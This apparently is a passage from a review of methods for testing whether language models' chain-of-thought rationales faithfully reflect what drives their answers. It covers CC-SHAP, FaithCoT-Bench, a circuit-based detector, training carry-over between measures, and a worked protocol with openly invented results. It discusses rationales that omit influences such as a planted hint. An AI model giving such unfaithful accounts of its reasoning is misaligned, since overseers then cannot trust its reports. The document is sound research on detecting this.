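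Parcalabescu and Frank think CC-SHAP gets closer to a model's internal workings, but they still class it as a measure of self-consistency. That caution seems right, because in their main results the highest score for rationales written before the answer was 0.35, from GPT-2 on a two-option task where the model was right 49% of the time, which is about chance.

Their criticism applies to any test that only compares outputs. It applies less to the method Tutek and colleagues published two years later, which erases a reasoning step from the model's parameters. But Parcalabescu and Frank doubt that access to the parameters would settle whether an explanation is faithful, because nobody has established how much the parameters behind the explanation can differ from those behind the answer before the explanation stops being faithful.

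### Expert labels for single rationales

Most of these tests produce a rate for a whole model, which doesn't show whether a particular rationale is faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* labels 1,183 individual rationales written by Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions cover logic (LogiQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), algebra (AQuA) and biomedicine.

Two experts labelled each rationale by looking for signs of unfaithfulness in the text. Some signs suggest post-hoc reasoning, such as arguing at length for the chosen option and barely discussing the other options. Other signs suggest a broken chain of reasoning, such as skipping an essential step. Skipped steps were the most common sign overall. Under the experts' instructions, a rationale with factual or logical errors could still be faithful.

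| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 | 23% |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 | 52% |

The experts' final agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.81 to 0.97 depending on the subject. But they had discussed their disagreements by then and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve, so this figure doesn't show how often two people would agree independently.

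The larger problem, which Jacovi and Goldberg raised, is that people can't see from the text how a model reached its answer. Parcalabescu and Frank say a human study of faithfulness is currently impossible because nobody knows how 7 billion parameters interact to produce one prediction. For example, a model that discusses only one option may really have considered only that one.

Some of the labels are debatable even as judgments of the written text alone. In one example, a model is asked what "coma" originally stood for. It writes that the word comes from a Greek word for deep sleep, concludes that it did not stand for any phrase, and picks the right option. The experts labelled this unfaithful because the model overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation, but the conclusion follows from the Greek origin.

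The researchers used their labels to score eleven ways of detecting unfaithful rationales. F1 combines the share of flagged rationales that the experts also called unfaithful with the share of unfaithful rationales that the method flagged. The table shows some of the results for the two small models. The F1 columns show the published scores averaged over the four subjects, and the kappa columns show agreement with the experts on LogiQA.

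| Method | F1, Llama | F1, Qwen | Kappa, Llama | Kappa, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 40 | 40 | −0.15 | −0.06 |
| Insert a mistake | 57 | 47 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Make the model answer early | 51 | 40 | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Remove steps | 40 | 34 | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| Trace the answer's probability | 51 | 43 | −0.16 | −0.20 |
| Judge model checks each step | 67 | 62 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Judge model assesses faithfulness | 74 | 71 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

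Random guessing should have a kappa of about 0, but it scored −0.15 for Llama, so chance can move these figures by about that much. Most of the edits did no better than chance on LogiQA. On AQuA, where each step of the algebra tends to depend on the one before, inserting a mistake reached a kappa of 0.54 for Llama but only 0.11 for Qwen.

The researchers conclude that judge models are the best detectors. But the comparison favours judges, because it scores each method on how well it matches the experts' labels. Judges read the same text as the experts and look for the same signs, and the judging prompt published with the benchmark describes the same two categories. Cutting a rationale short tests whether the answer changes, which a reader can't see from the text. When that result conflicts with an expert's label, either could be wrong, and the label isn't obviously better evidence.

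### A detector that traces the computation

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, tried to add evidence from inside the model. Their detector, CIE-Scorer, works on Llama-3.1-8B in four steps:

1. In each sentence of the rationale, it picks a few important tokens. These are tokens where the model was unsure what to write and where a different choice would have changed the rest of the sentence and what came next.
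2. It traces a circuit for those tokens, which is a map of how features inside the model influence one another. A feature with activation 2 and a connection of strength 0.3 contributes 0.6 to the next feature.
3. It compresses each sentence's circuit into a list of numbers, and makes a second list from the model's average activations while processing that sentence.
4. It links the sentences into two graphs, one from each set of lists, and calculates the distance $s$ between them. A large distance counts as a sign of unfaithfulness.

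The detector has to learn how to compress and compare the lists, and it learns from the FaithCoT-Bench labels. With $y = 1$ for a rationale that the experts called unfaithful and 0 for a faithful one, the loss for one rationale is

$$(1-y)\,s + y\max(0,\, m - s).$$

With a margin $m$ of 1, a distance of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.3 if the label is "faithful" and 0.7 if it is "unfaithful". Training therefore moves the two graphs closer together when the label is "faithful" and further apart when it is "unfaithful". After training, a large distance means that the rationale resembles those the experts called unfaithful. It is not independent evidence that the text and the computation diverged, especially since both graphs come from the model's activations.

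Shen and colleagues report the best results on all four subjects, with F1 scores of 60.8 on LogiQA, 71.5 on TruthfulQA, 72.8 on AQuA and 79.7 on biomedicine. But they leave out the benchmark's strongest method, the judge that assesses faithfulness, which scored 77.7, 69.7, 67.8 and 79.2 on the same subjects and has a higher average (73.6 against 71.2). They also list the mistake test's accuracy on AQuA as 71.6%, while the benchmark lists it as 81.6%, which is higher than the detector's 77.0%.

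The detector also transferred poorly between algebra and the other subjects. In most of those pairings, its F1 was less than half that of a detector trained on the target subject. The approach may become useful, but it would need better training labels.

### When a gain on one measure carries over

If two measures capture the same property, training a model to score better on one should also improve its score on the other. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a method called FaithMATE in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. The study is also a chapter of Sun's thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

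They used Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on OpenBookQA and LogiQA. For each question, they generated several rationales and scored them on one measure. They then trained the model either to imitate the best rationale or, through DPO, to prefer the best to the worst. If $f_j$ is another measure, $c$ is a rationale from before training and $c'$ is one from after training on measure $f_i$, the carry-over is

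$$\delta(f_i, f_j) = f_j(c') - f_j(c).$$

The prompt-based measures were CC-SHAP and the four edits to the rationale from 2023: cutting it, inserting a mistake, paraphrasing it and replacing it with filler. The weight-based measure erased a reasoning step. The table adds up the published counts for the two datasets.

| Trained on | Measured on | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four edits | Erasing a step | 40 of 48 (83%) |
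| Erasing a step | The prompt-based measures | 47 of 55 (85%) |
| One of the four edits | Another of the four edits | 96 of 144 (67%) |

Sun and colleagues conclude that erasing is the more reliable training target. The totals hardly support this, since 85% is barely more than 83%, and the second row leaves out one poorly performing set-up that the first row includes. Two of the edits, cutting and filler, support it better, because they improved in all 11 cases after training on erasing. The gains also varied in size. On LogiQA, training on the filler measure improved erasing about 79% as much as training on erasing directly, while training on the cutting measure improved it about 23% as much.

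Gains carried over unevenly among the four edits, which is the more useful finding. Training on inserted mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. A model scores better on paraphrasing if it keeps its answer when the text changes, but better on the other three edits if it changes its answer. A model that becomes more sensitive to any change in its rationale will therefore improve on those three and may get worse on paraphrasing, the reverse of what happened with GPT-2.

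In an experiment that combined two trained versions of Llama, the cutting score on OpenBookQA rose from 0.12 to 0.38, while the paraphrasing score moved away from its ideal of 0, from −0.022 to −0.040. Someone who reported only the cutting score could claim that the model had become three times as faithful.

Some of the shared gains may also simply come from training that made the models more confident in their answers. The scores for the edits record how far the probability of the original answer falls, and a higher probability can fall further, so greater confidence could raise several scores at once. Sun and colleagues claim to show only how the measures move together, not that any of them is valid.

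### A protocol for one small model

Because the measures capture different things, anyone assessing a model needs several of them and some idea of how to read them together. Suppose a team wants to assess a model with 3 billion parameters on 400 questions with four options each. They could proceed as follows:

1. Ask for direct answers, then ask again with the options in a random new order.
2. Ask for a rationale and an answer, changing nothing else in the prompt. Repeat this with new random draws to measure sampling noise.
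3. Take the first set of rationales and delete any sentence that names the chosen option. Remove the second half of each rationale and record the answer, then remove the whole rationale.
4. Replace each rationale with an argument for a different option, chosen at random. As a control, use a rationale written for another question.
5. Plant a hint toward an option the model did not choose.
6. Have two people who know the subject read 50 rationales, drawn at random from those with right answers.

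All the results in this table are invented.

| Measurement | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Direct answer right | 58% |
| Same option after reordering | 70% |
| Same letter after reordering | 30% |
| Right with a rationale | 66% |
| Answer differs between two runs with a rationale | 16% |
| Answer changes without the second half of the rationale | 12% |
| Answer changes without the whole rationale | 20% |
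| Answer switches to the option that a swapped-in argument supports | 62% |
| Answer switches to that option after a rationale for another question | 8% |
| Switches after a hint | 90 to the hinted option, 36 to the other two |
| Rationales for the hinted option that mention the hint | 18 of 90 |
| Right answers with an unsound rationale | 10 of 50 |

### The margin of error

For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ randomly chosen questions, the usual 95% margin of error is about

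$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Two of the invented results are rates of 20%, but they differ greatly in precision. For the answers that change without a rationale, $n$ is 400 and the margin is 4 points, so the true rate is probably between 16% and 24%. For the unsound rationales, $n$ is 50 and the margin is 11 points, so the true rate could be from 9% to 31%. To reduce that margin to 5 points, the readers would have to read about 250 rationales, nearly all of the 264 with right answers. The margin covers only the chance variation from which questions the team used. Reading more rationales won't correct for errors the readers miss.

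### Reading the results together

The team should check for letter bias first because it can distort other results. Without letter bias, the model would keep the same letter about 25% of the time after a random reordering. The observed rate of 30% suggests a slight bias, too small to explain why the direct answer usually matches the answer after a rationale.

Sampling noise matters more. The answer changed on 20% of questions when the team removed the rationale, but it also changed on 16% when they just ran the model again. If each run departs from the model's usual answer with probability $x$, two runs will disagree about $2x(1-x)$ of the time, which is 16% when $x$ is about 9%. So even if the answer without the rationale always matched the usual one, it would differ from a single run on about 9% of questions. The rationale then accounts for roughly 11 of the 20 points, if all questions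 are equally unstable.

The rationale had some effect, because accuracy rose by 8 points. For instance, of the 80 answers that differed, 50 might have gone from wrong to right, 18 from right to wrong, and 12 from one wrong option to another. Those 80 questions are good ones for the readers to check next, because the rationale may have determined the answers, and an unsound step could do harm.

Two of the results seem to conflict. Removing the rationale changed 20% of answers, which suggests that the answers depend little on it. Replacing it with an argument for another option moved 62% of answers to that option, which suggests that the answers depend heavily on the text the model is given. In the control, a rationale for a different question moved only 8% of answers to that option, so not just any strange text would have the same effect.

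Both results can be true of the same model, as they were for the small models Cox and colleagues tested on anachronisms. A model's own rationale usually agrees with its early leaning, so the text and the leaning conflict only when a different argument is swapped in. We therefore can't conclude from the 62% that the model's own rationales decided its answers, or from the 20% that it ignores text.

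The team can learn more by splitting the 62% by whether the original answer was right. If the model changed 57% of its right answers and 72% of its wrong ones, it can resist some bad arguments. If the two rates were equal, it would seem to follow whatever argument it reads.

The correction for chance described earlier removes about 18 of the 90 switches to the hinted option. The remaining 72 are answers that the hint changed, or 18% of all answers. At most 18 of these 72 (25%, with a margin of about 10 points) came with a rationale that mentioned the hint. The readers could still find most of the rationales sound because they were looking for errors, not for influences that the rationales left out.

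This team could reasonably use the rationales to check the subject matter, since readers found no fault in 40 of 50, but not to find out whether something else in the prompt had swayed the model.

The next table lists what a good score on each measure would and would not establish. Four of the measures need access to the model's internals or labelled examples.

| Measure and good score | What it would establish | What it would not establish |
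|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is higher with a rationale | Writing helps the model on this test | That the steps are sound, or that they report what produced the gain |
| The model picks the same option after reordering | It responds to what the options say more than to their letters | That it knows why the option is right |
| Repeated runs agree | Sampling noise is low | That the answer is right, since a fixed mistake or letter bias also repeats |
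| Cutting the rationale changes the answer more often than noise would | The answer depends on the text | That the text includes everything that mattered |
| The answer follows a swapped-in argument | Written reasoning can move the model | That its own rationale decided the original answer |
| Rationales mention a planted hint | The model discloses that kind of cue | That it would disclose others, such as an option's position |
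| Readers find the rationales sound | The premises are true and the conclusions follow | That the model used them |
| Erasing a step from the model changes the answer | The erased knowledge probably contributed | That the erasure did no other damage, or that the rationale omits nothing |
| A probe can't predict the answer before the rationale | This probe found no early answer | That the model had none |
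| CC-SHAP is high | Similar parts of the question influence the answer and the rationale | That the reasoning behind both is the same |
| A judge or detector that matches expert labels finds no fault | The text lacks the usual warning signs | That the rationale is faithful |
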